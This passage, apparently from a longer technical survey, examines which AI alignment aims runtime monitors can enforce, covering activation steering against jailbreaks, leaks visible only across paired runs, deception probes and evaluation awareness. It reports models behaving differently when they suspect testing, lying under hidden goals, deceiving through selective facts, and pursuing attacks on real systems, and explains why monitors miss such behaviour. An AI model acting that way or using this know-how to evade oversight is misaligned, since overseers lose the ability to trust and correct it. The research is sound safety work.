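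At the standard strength, three of the four models kept their general abilities almost intact. Their scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by less than two percentage points. The fourth model, Qwen2-1.5B, fell from 25% to 13%. The polytope method, two simpler ways of editing activations, and BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength all caused nearly the same drop, so any edit to this small model's activations may cause it.

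Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 on Qwen2-1.5B cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 25% to 3%, but it also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 29% to 77% and lowered the model's MMLU score from 56% to 38%.

The Gemma-2-9B results show most clearly that a model's activations can satisfy the enforced condition while its answers are still harmful. BarrierSteer stopped every standard attack, but about half of the adaptive attacks succeeded, and this rate varied widely between training runs. The formula enforced the same inequality in both tests, so the adaptive attacker only had to find prompts that led to harmful answers despite it.

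## The scheduling assistant: policies that no single run can break

Probes, gates on tool calls and activation caps all check one run at a time. They can't enforce some policies, even with perfect predicates, because a violation shows up only when two runs are compared. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies such a policy, using the example of an assistant that reads its user's calendar.

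### Two harmless messages

The user asks the assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant may not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is taken.

| Run | Reason for the busy slot | Free slots | Slot offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary meeting | 10 and 11 | 10 |
| B | confidential interview | 10 and 11 | 11 |

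Each message offers a free slot, and neither mentions an interview. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habits can infer from the offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. The messages look the same whether the assistant is just breaking a tie in an odd way or following an attacker's planted instruction.

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the example in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and added a guard that checked every step for permission, purpose, consent and the origin of the data. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs. Labelling sensitive data, as Tether does for files, doesn't solve the problem either. If the monitor follows only copied values, it finds nothing, because no part of the calendar entry reaches the message. If it labels everything the assistant writes after reading the entry, it blocks both messages and nearly every other one.

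### Hyperproperties, noninterference and 2-safety

Clarkson and Schneider named these policies in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it classifies whole systems, each represented by the set of all runs it can produce.

The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. It is too strict for the scheduling assistant. The calendar is secret, but the offers ought to depend on which slots are free. Pandey and colleagues therefore require, for every two runs $t$ and $t'$ of the system,

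$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \implies \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the public input (the request), $\mathrm{hi}$ is the secret input (the calendar) and $\mathrm{obs}$ is what the assistant discloses. The function $D$ keeps only the part of the calendar that is allowed to influence the disclosure, the free or busy status of each slot. The function $\alpha$ keeps the parts of the message that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given, and ignores the exact wording.

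Runs A and B have the same request and the same free slots but different offers, so together they violate the policy, whatever the assistant does in other runs. A hyperproperty is called 2-safety if every violation can be shown by two finite runs, regardless of what other runs the system can produce. An ordinary safety property is similar, except that one finite run is enough to show a violation. Schneider's policy on average execution time isn't 2-safety, because enough fast runs can always make up for two slow ones.

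An ordinary monitor can still enforce other calendar policies. In another test, Pandey and colleagues limited how much of the calendar an agent could disclose in total. This limit is a safety property because the total depends only on a single run. Qwen3-30B, a model with public weights, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

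### Why a monitor of single runs detects nothing

Suppose a system can produce only one run, $t$. The only pair to check is $t$ with itself, and the disclosures are identical, so the system complies and an alarm on $t$ would be false. Because $t$ could be any run, a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm, so it detects no violations.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more capable judge doesn't help. It does rely on a strict requirement, since a system with a single possible run is artificial and real monitors accept some false alarms. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for monitors that make errors. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of what the monitor sees when the system complies, and $P_1$ the distribution when it leaks. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of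 leaks it blocks and the share of compliant runs it allows, is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose the user has an interview on half of all days. A leaky assistant offers slot 11 on those days and slot 10 on the others, while a compliant assistant chooses between the two slots at random with equal probability. Both assistants therefore offer each slot half the time. If the monitor sees only the offer, TV is 0, so no monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy.

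The coin-tossing assistant also shows why the formula needs changing for language models, which choose their words partly at random. The assistant violates the formula because its offers can differ between two runs with the same free slots, yet it reveals nothing about the interview. The sensible policy for such agents is that the probability of each offer must not depend on the secret reason.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that has access to only one run's request, free slots and offer can't decide whether an arbitrary random agent meets this policy. Both a safe agent and a leaky one could have produced whatever the monitor is given, so it will be wrong about one of them whether or not it raises an alarm. Comparing runs helps but never gives certainty, because any finite number of runs is also consistent with an agent that leaks very slightly.

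### Nine judges, one run and then two

Pandey and colleagues gave nine language models ten variants of the scheduling example, three times each. The models first judged every action separately. As controls, they judged a harmless pair of runs that offered the same slot, and a run that openly forwarded information to an outsider. Finally, each model saw both leaky runs together. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model blocked at least one action or flagged the pair.

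| Judge | Leak, one action at a time | Harmless pair, one action at a time | Open forwarding | Leak, both runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max, Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 | 0 | 30 | 17 |

Kimi's three blocks don't show that it recognized the leak, since it also blocked a harmless run and never saw the second run. Llama's result of 17 shows that a judge can have all the necessary evidence and still miss the violation. The study doesn't report how often the judges flagged harmless pairs when they saw both runs, so the last column may overstate how useful the judges would be.

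One could ask the judge to imagine the second run. Xu tested this on a different leak, in which an assistant serving several customers might state another customer's data, such as a delivery address. The values were interchangeable, so a single run contained no sign of a leak.

| What the judge had | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine and compare a second | 50.4% |
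| Two real runs, no rule for comparing them | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

The imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, usually because the judge repeated the value it had just seen. Even with two real runs, the judges needed to know what to compare.

### What access to activations adds

The theorem about random agents assumes that the monitor sees only the request, the authorized view of the calendar and the disclosure. It therefore doesn't directly cover a monitor that reads activations, which might reveal the reason for the busy slot. Pandey and colleagues don't discuss activations, so the arguments in the rest of this subsection are inferences from their proofs and from Xu's bound.

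Knowing the reason helps somewhat. In the coin example, the leaky assistant produces only two combinations, "interview, slot 11" and "ordinary meeting, slot 10", while the compliant assistant produces all four equally often. TV rises from 0 to 0.5, so the best balanced accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. The monitor achieves this by blocking the two combinations that the leaky assistant uses, which catches every leaky run but also blocks half of the compliant ones. It also needs the assistant's code in advance. A monitor that reads the calendar gets the same benefit without any activations.

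The monitor must determine whether the reason influenced the offer, and finding the reason in the activations doesn't establish that. An assistant has to read the calendar to find free slots, so its activations may well contain "interview" even if it always offers the earliest free slot. A probe that blocks whenever it detects "interview" would stop this compliant assistant on every interview day. It would also miss half of the leak in the other assistant, because the colleague can infer from an offer of slot 10 that there is no interview, and on that day the probe has nothing to detect.

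In real models, too, information can be present without strongly influencing behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the model's awareness of being tested had only modest effects on its behaviour.

Reading more activations from the same run doesn't solve the problem. Two networks could have identical weights except for those leaving one neuron, which is active only when the calendar contains an interview. In the first network those outgoing weights are zero, and in the second they push the model towards slot 11. On an ordinary day the neuron is inactive in both, so every activation is identical and both networks offer slot 10. The first network complies and the second leaks, but no monitor can distinguish them using the activations of that run.

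A developer who has the weights can tell them apart, but has to either compute the network's response to a different calendar, which amounts to a second run, or prove something about all calendars at once. Prophecy's solver struggled to finish such proofs even for networks that recognize digits. The developer could also train a probe on many pairs of runs, labelled by whether the secret changed the offer. The comparison then happens during training, and at runtime the probe only estimates the result of such a comparison.

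### Changing something and running again

The most direct test is to replace "interview" with "ordinary meeting" in the calendar, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their initial analysis had found a significant difference between the two conditions, but it used the wrong $\alpha$ in the formula. Their program was counting an incidental difference in wording, while the slots offered were identical.

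Anthropic used the same approach to study incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic at first concluded from their written reasoning that they believed it. Its researchers later restarted the models partway through the transcripts, with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

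A developer can also edit the activations, for example by subtracting a direction that represents "interview" before the later layers read the vector. This also compares runs, but it gives weaker evidence. If the offer changes, the edit may have disturbed something besides the interview. If it doesn't change, the model may have recovered the information from other directions or from the calendar text, which is still in the prompt. Editing the calendar is therefore better for the scheduling assistant. Editing activations makes more sense when the developer wants to change a conclusion that no single line of the prompt contains, such as the model's conclusion that it is being tested.

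Every comparison requires at least one extra run, and randomness raises that to many more. Two runs with the same calendar will rarely produce the same text, so a monitor that blocks whenever two texts differ would block almost everything. Comparing only the slot offered avoids most of these false alarms but misses leaks elsewhere in the message. In Xu's tests, judges that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in a detail mentioned in passing. When told to compare everything, they caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail but also flagged 75.7% of compliant cases.

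Even for the slot alone, the auditor has to estimate two probabilities. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in offers of slot 11 takes about 390 runs with each calendar. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes nearly 1,600. That many runs is practical for an audit before release, but not before every email.

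### Secure multi-execution

A system can avoid the comparison altogether by preventing the secret from reaching the public output. Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, do this by running a program once for each security level. With two levels, secret and public, the system

1. starts a public run, in which a default value replaces every secret input,
2. starts a secret run, which receives the real inputs,
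3. releases public outputs only from the public run and secret outputs only from the secret run.

One of their examples is a script in a webmail page that copies the text of the user's email into a web address and requests an image from that address, which sends the text to a stranger's server. The public run makes the request, but with an undefined value where the email text would be. The secret run has the text but can't make the request.

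For the scheduling assistant, the public run would receive a calendar with the reasons removed and write the message to the colleague. A run with the full calendar could write private notes to the user. The message can't depend on the interview because the run that writes it has no information about the interview. Pandey and colleagues suggest this design for agents, and note that it gives up any benefit the assistant could have gained from the hidden context. For example, the assistant couldn't leave the user time to recover after the interview.

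Strictly speaking, the calendar is partly public here, because the free slots may affect the message. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extended the technique to this kind of controlled release.

Devriese and Piessens prove that secure multi-execution is sound for every program in a simple deterministic language. It is also transparent: if a program already leaked nothing, even through when or whether it finishes, its inputs and outputs stay the same whenever its normal run finishes. A monitor of single runs can't be both sound and transparent. Secure multi-execution avoids this limit because, like the rewriter of Hamlen and colleagues, it changes what a leaky program does without determining whether the program leaks. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) notes that all known methods for preventing leaks without false alarms rely on running the program more than once.

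In tests with JavaScript programs, running the two copies one after the other usually at least doubled the running time but needed little extra memory. Running them in parallel on two cores increased the running time by 2% to 25% for most programs and memory use by 50% to 100%. A program that spent most of its time waiting for input and output became faster, because the two copies could wait at the same time.

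Devriese and Piessens saw no fundamental obstacle to applying the technique to programs that behave randomly, but left the proof to future work. For a language model, the technique would have a large advantage over an audit because nobody has to compare the two runs, so there is no sampling error and one extra run is enough.

### Behaving the same when tested

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a policy of the same form. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it as asking for "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed". In the formula, $\mathrm{low}$ is the task, the secret is the model's belief about whether it is in a test, and $\alpha$ keeps the relevant part of its conduct, such as whether it cheats. Xu classifies this policy as 2-safety but doesn't test it, so applying the results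 above to it is an inference. One honest answer during a test doesn't show whether a model is always honest or honest only in tests.

The simplest comparison changes the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and the added line may also have reminded the model to behave well.

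A model may suspect a test without any such line, and editing its activations is useful in that case. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) covers an audit of this kind. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers found internal features related to being evaluated that had become more active during the later stages of training. They derived steering directions from these features and from contrasting pairs of statements that a scenario was real or fictional. They then suppressed these directions and compared the model's behaviour with that of the unmodified model. The steered model was less likely to mention being tested and, in some cases, more likely to give misaligned responses.

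According to a secondhand account, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0% in Anthropic's usual tests and roughly 8% with test awareness suppressed. If each condition had 75 runs, 6 runs were misaligned in one and none in the other, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The 8% is the rate under one particular edit, not in real use, and that edit may have removed only part of the awareness or changed other things as well.

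Two later experiments address these doubts in smaller models. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a certain kind of annotation to its code mainly during tests, so they knew how it behaved in deployment. Steering made it behave the same way during tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering an 8-billion-weight model along a direction that separates tests from deployment changed its behaviour on three tasks, while random directions of matched strength reproduced none of these effects. The steering also modestly reduced accuracy on general tasks.

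*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect also varies across several open models. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, Anthropic ran a similar audit on Claude Mythos Preview, and steering against test awareness and related concepts made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse. The steering had little effect on deception or power-seeking, and the steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without steering.

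For its newest models, Anthropic publishes a score based on single runs. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates how much awareness of being tested influenced a choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The score is meant to measure the influence of awareness and not only its presence, but the judge has no second run for comparison and must guess what the model would have done if it had been unaware. Xu's judges did no better than chance when they had to imagine the other run, although, unlike Anthropic's investigator, they couldn't look inside the model.

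Detecting evaluation awareness is error-prone. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could detect it from the activations of all six open models tested, with a best AUROC above 0.7 for each, but that the probe readings only partly matched what the models wrote.

A developer could instead try to enforce the policy in the manner of secure multi-execution, by giving every run the same belief. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents being tested, the update

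$$h \leftarrow h + (c - \langle h, v\rangle)\, v$$

sets the projection to the same value $c$ in every run, during tests and in real use. This proposal is an inference from activation capping, and its guarantee is just as narrow. In secure multi-execution, the public run never receives the secret. Here the clues that suggest a test are still in the prompt, and later layers can read them again through other directions. To match the original guarantee, the developer would have to remove those clues, which means making the tests indistinguishable from real use.

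## Which alignment aims can be enforced at runtime

A monitor that observes one run at a time cannot stop the scheduling assistant from leaking the interview without also blocking harmless messages, because checking the policy requires comparing runs. Other alignment aims face different limits, and the table sorts ten of them by the kind of policy they express. A "yes" in the last column assumes that the monitor's predicates are correct and that the monitor can act before the event takes effect.

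| Aim | Formal policy | Class | What the monitor must observe | Can it prevent a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disallowed content | at no step is the text so far disallowed | safety | the text, or activations that reveal its content | yes |
| No outside message after reading private data | no read at step $i$ with an outside message at a step $j > i$ | safety | every read and every message | yes |
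| Stopping within $k$ steps of an order | after an order at step $i$, no action later than step $i + k$ | safety | orders and actions | yes |
| Stopping eventually | after an order, only finitely many actions | liveness | orders and actions | only by setting a deadline |
| Completing the user's task | at some step, the task is done | liveness | the state of the task | no |
| Not asserting what the model represents as false | at no step does the model assert $s$ while representing $s$ as false | safety | assertions and beliefs | yes |
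| Not deceiving over a long exchange | the model never selects what it tells the user in order to create a false belief | hyperproperty | what the model would have said with other aims | only in part |
| Equal treatment across protected groups | changing only a person's group never changes the decision | hyperproperty (2-safety) | the decisions in both cases | not from one decision |
| Average error rate of at most 5% | the mean over all possible runs is at most 5% | hyperproperty | correct answers, and how likely each run is | no |
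| Good goals | on every possible input, the model would pursue acceptable ends | hyperproperty | behaviour on inputs that never occur | no, only some of the effects |

Some of these classifications come from the literature, and the rest are inferences from the definitions. The rule about messages is Schneider's example. Wayne, in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties*, classifies "we always complete every request" as liveness and says that a limit on average response time is neither safety nor liveness. The same classifications apply to completing tasks and to error rates, respectively. Pandey and colleagues classify several aims for agents as safety properties of single runs, including staying within the user's task and within the user's consent.

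### Deadlines

If an operator orders an agent to stop within $k$ steps, any action at step $k+1$ permanently violates the policy. If the operator requires only that the agent stop eventually, no finite record violates the policy, because the agent could still stop at the next step. Schneider draws the same distinction for availability, between waiting forever for a resource and waiting longer than a fixed maximum.

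Shutdown is easier to enforce than availability. Blocking an agent's actions does what the operator asked for, whereas stopping a program doesn't give a waiting user the printer. The time limit for shutdown can even be in seconds, since the monitor can block every action from the deadline on. This requires the monitor to control all of the agent's actions, because a job the agent has scheduled on another computer will still run.

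The deadline also interrupts agents that would have stopped properly. Suppose moving a database takes 40 steps, and the order to stop arrives after step 10. With $k = 20$, the monitor cuts the agent off at step 30 and leaves the database partly moved. An agent that finished the move and then stopped would have satisfied "stop eventually". A larger $k$ would let this agent finish, but would also give a disobedient agent more time. No value of $k$ reproduces the original policy, because some agent would have stopped one step after the deadline. An edit automaton that holds actions back until the run complies doesn't help either. Every finite part of the run already complies, so the automaton would release each action immediately.

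A deadline can also turn "complete the task" into a safety property, but with less benefit. If the policy is "never take more than 500 steps without completing the task", the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent at step 500, but this leaves the user without a result. A monitor can at least keep completion possible, for example by stopping the agent from deleting the only copy of a file the user wants edited.

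### Equal treatment

If a lender approves a man and would have rejected a woman with the same finances, it takes two runs to show the violation. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, bring a related policy within a monitor's reach by changing what counts as a run. They treat the whole log of decisions as one run. If $x_i$ is the data on applicant $i$ and $z_i$ is the decision, the log complies if

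$$d_X(x_i, x_j) \le \epsilon \implies d_Z(z_i, z_j) \le \delta \quad \text{for all } i, j$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ measure how far apart two applicants or two decisions are. In other words, similar applicants must get similar decisions. Once the log contains a pair that breaks this rule, no later decision can repair it, so the policy on the log is a safety property. The monitor compares each new decision with those for similar applicants in the past.

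This substitute is weaker than the original. Gupta and colleagues prove that if a classifier treats all similar inputs alike, its log always complies, but that a compliant log doesn't show that the classifier is fair. If no woman with those finances ever applies, the log contains no sign of the problem. Enforcing the policy can also repeat a mistake. If the lender wrongly rejected the first of two similar applicants, the monitor can keep the log consistent only by making the lender reject the second too.

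Another notion of equal treatment compares approval rates between groups. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) points out that automata-based monitors can't handle the statistics needed to check this. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds conditional probabilities to the language developers use to write the monitor.

For the decisions made so far, the arithmetic is simple. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as coin tosses. If $x_t$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the share of approvals after $t$ decisions is

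$$R_t = \frac{x_t + (t-1)\,R_{t-1}}{t}$$

However, a monitor that has seen a lender reject everyone up to decision $k$ can't determine whether the long-run share of approvals will be 0 or 1, because the lender might keep rejecting everyone or approve everyone after that.

Cano and colleagues also prove that an enforcer can keep the share of approved applicants close to a target $p$, whatever the process does. It approves the next applicant if the share is at or below $p$ and rejects the applicant otherwise. The $t$-th decision moves the share by at most $1/t$, so this works if the policy allows deviations of that size. Using the same target for every group would equalize the approval rates, regardless of whether applicants could repay a loan. The researchers acknowledge that the enforcer is not designed to minimize interventions.

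### Four versions of an error limit

Small changes in wording can move a limit on errors from one class to another. The last column applies to a system that makes independent errors at a true rate of 4%, below a 5% limit.

| Wording | Class | Runs that a monitor would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all possible runs is at most 5% | hyperproperty | no single run violates it |
| In an endless run, the error rate settles at 5% or less | liveness | no finite part of a run violates it |
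| No run of 1,000 decisions contains more than 50 errors | safety | about 5% |
| At no point in a run does the error rate so far exceed 5% | safety | at least 54% |

The last version stops so many acceptable runs because a single error among the first 19 decisions puts the rate above 5%, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.96^{19} \approx 0.54$. The limit of 50 errors is a much better substitute, although it still stops one in twenty runs of a system that meets the original aim.

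Both enforceable versions require the monitor to receive information about errors in time. A lender, for example, may not find out for months that a loan was a mistake, and by then the monitor can count the error but not prevent it.

### Honesty as a test on a single run

A monitor that reads only text can check a statement against its world knowledge, but it can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and the truth from another. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes two models trained to have hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

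This is why activations promise more for honesty than for most other aims. Let $C$ be the conversation before a reply $r$, let $S(r)$ be the statements that $r$ asserts, and let $\mathrm{Bel}(\neg s \mid C)$ mean that the model believes $s$ to be false in that context. The policy is that no reply satisfies

$$\mathrm{Bel}(\neg s \mid C) \quad \text{for some } s \in S(r)$$

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a statement of this kind a knowing falsehood. If the model's belief can be read from its activations, one run is enough to check the reply. A later confession doesn't undo the lie, so a policy against knowing falsehoods is a safety property. A monitor could enforce the policy by withholding each reply until a probe has scored it.

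Whether an honesty aim is a safety property also depends on its wording. "The model never asserts anything false" is a safety property, but the monitor would need a way to check the facts, and it would block honest mistakes as well as lies. "The model never leaves a lie uncorrected" is not a safety property, because a correction can always come later.

The difficulty is to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

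- the context clearly supports it, as when a tool has just reported it,
- the model states it once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it,
- the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

The second kind compares a run under pressure with a run without it, so checking honesty still partly requires comparing runs. The researchers make the comparison when they label the examples, and the probe has to estimate the result from one run.

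### The 2025 deception probe

The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). For their main training set, the researchers paired statements of fact with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They trained a linear probe to tell from the activations on each statement, excluding its last few tokens, which instruction the model had been given. They scored a reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

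The probe achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios unlike its training data. It also reportedly detected at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, when it should have used the average score of each reply. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

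Cooney and colleagues then tested this method and others on models that lie for different reasons. When they prompted 31 open-weight models to lie about trivia, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. They also trained 13 models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender or deliberately doing badly at mathematics. On these models, balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUROC was still 0.75, so the activations contained some signal, but a threshold set on ordinary replies barely separated lies from honest answers. A probe trained on the model's answer to the question "did you lie?" reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

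A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82. That score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only the lies that the reasoning revealed.

Strict thresholds are also a problem in newer work. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 on records of Gemini agents at work. It detected 56.8% of the deceptive records when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records afterwards. It therefore had no access to Gemini's beliefs, and its result is stronger evidence about recognizing deception in text than about detecting it from the deceiving model's own activations.

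### The problem of labels

All of these tests need examples that are known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have them. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned something equally simple. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the other party believes and compare runs to see whether the behaviour changes.

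Role-play causes another ambiguity. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a dramatic scene that described the agent's posture and voice. The benchmark would count the agent's assurances as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. They think the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

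The obvious remedies also have problems. If researchers label statements using a model's written reasoning, they count as honest any lie that the reasoning doesn't reveal. They can instead train a belief into the model, but then they have to check that the model holds it, which is the original problem. Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in which researchers who must prove that a model is lying can collect only lies that some method already detects, and these may be the easy ones.

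### Replies to the objection

Hollinsworth and colleagues pursue a narrower aim, detecting only statements the model knows are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Most of their labels don't depend on a theory of the model's mind, because the conversation shows what is true, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool call. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

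They then tested their probes on agents that had secretly received a second task. After each tool call, the monitor added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. It filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and compared the probe's scores for the two. On one benchmark the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The monitor wrote both answers, so the agent never told the lie itself. The method uses a detector of falsehoods to enforce a different aim, keeping the agent within the user's task.

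The results on hidden goals bear more directly on honesty. Across eight models trained to deny a goal, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, just above 0.8 for two and 0.63 for one. These scores are much better than those of the older probes. But the researchers again used written reasoning to decide which denials counted as lies, so the circularity remains. The probe also did no better overall than a simpler method that measures how likely the model is to admit the lie when asked (the medians were 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the simpler method).

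Another reply is to specify whose belief counts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's consistent answers as its ordinary assistant self. The researchers had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth. In the first test, true answers came from the assistant and false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. In the second, they placed both true and false answers under the character's prompt.

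A third test separated truth from obedience to instructions. The user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scored "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, against "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
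| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks the pair in the wrong order. The older probes had apparently learned, at least in part, to detect whether the model was following instructions. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues included training examples in which the prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising. The results with characters are better evidence, because the training data contained no characters.

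A monitor that enforced this definition of lying would stop a model from playing a flat-earther in a comedy. The researchers chose the definition because a false claim can mislead a reader regardless of why the model makes it. A company could make an exception for fiction, but users could then get false claims by asking for a story.

Even a very low probe score doesn't show that a model has hidden the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which a model should tell a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and give a rival the opposite number. In conversations with allies, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be tracking either one. On a model that lied to every rival, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number, while one trained on both kinds of conversation reached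 1.000.

The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled examples with rivals. The secret number was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the number rather than a belief about it.

Together, these replies make a monitor for knowing falsehoods look feasible where the conversation establishes the facts. They only partly answer the objection from Smith and colleagues. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception by a more capable model, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does.

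### Deception without a false statement

A model can also deceive without saying anything it believes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steers business customers who ask about computing power towards a fictional provider, Bird Labs. The model could do this using only true statements about the strengths of Bird Labs and the weaknesses of its competitors, and even a perfect test for knowing falsehoods would then flag none of its messages.

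This is deceptive because of how the model selects its facts, which an auditor can detect only by comparing answers. The same model gives ordinary advice to customers on the free tier, so the auditor could ask the same question under both tiers.

A monitor that checks runs one at a time has to enforce a substitute for the original aim. Banning knowing falsehoods would still allow the selective advice, while banning all provider recommendations would stop it but also block the honest ones that customers want. The scheduling assistant has the same problem, because a monitor that reliably prevented the leak would block nearly every message.

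### Good goals

Whether a model has good goals depends on what it would do in situations that may never arise. Suppose one model would never copy itself to another computer, and a second would do so if it found an unguarded connection. Until such a connection appears, the two may behave identically. If they do, a monitor that observes only their actual runs must classify both the same way, so it misclassifies one of them.

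Inferring goals from behaviour is difficult. Smith and colleagues note that an observer who knows what an agent believes and does can often work out what it wants. Researchers can assume that animals have drives such as feeding and fleeing, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

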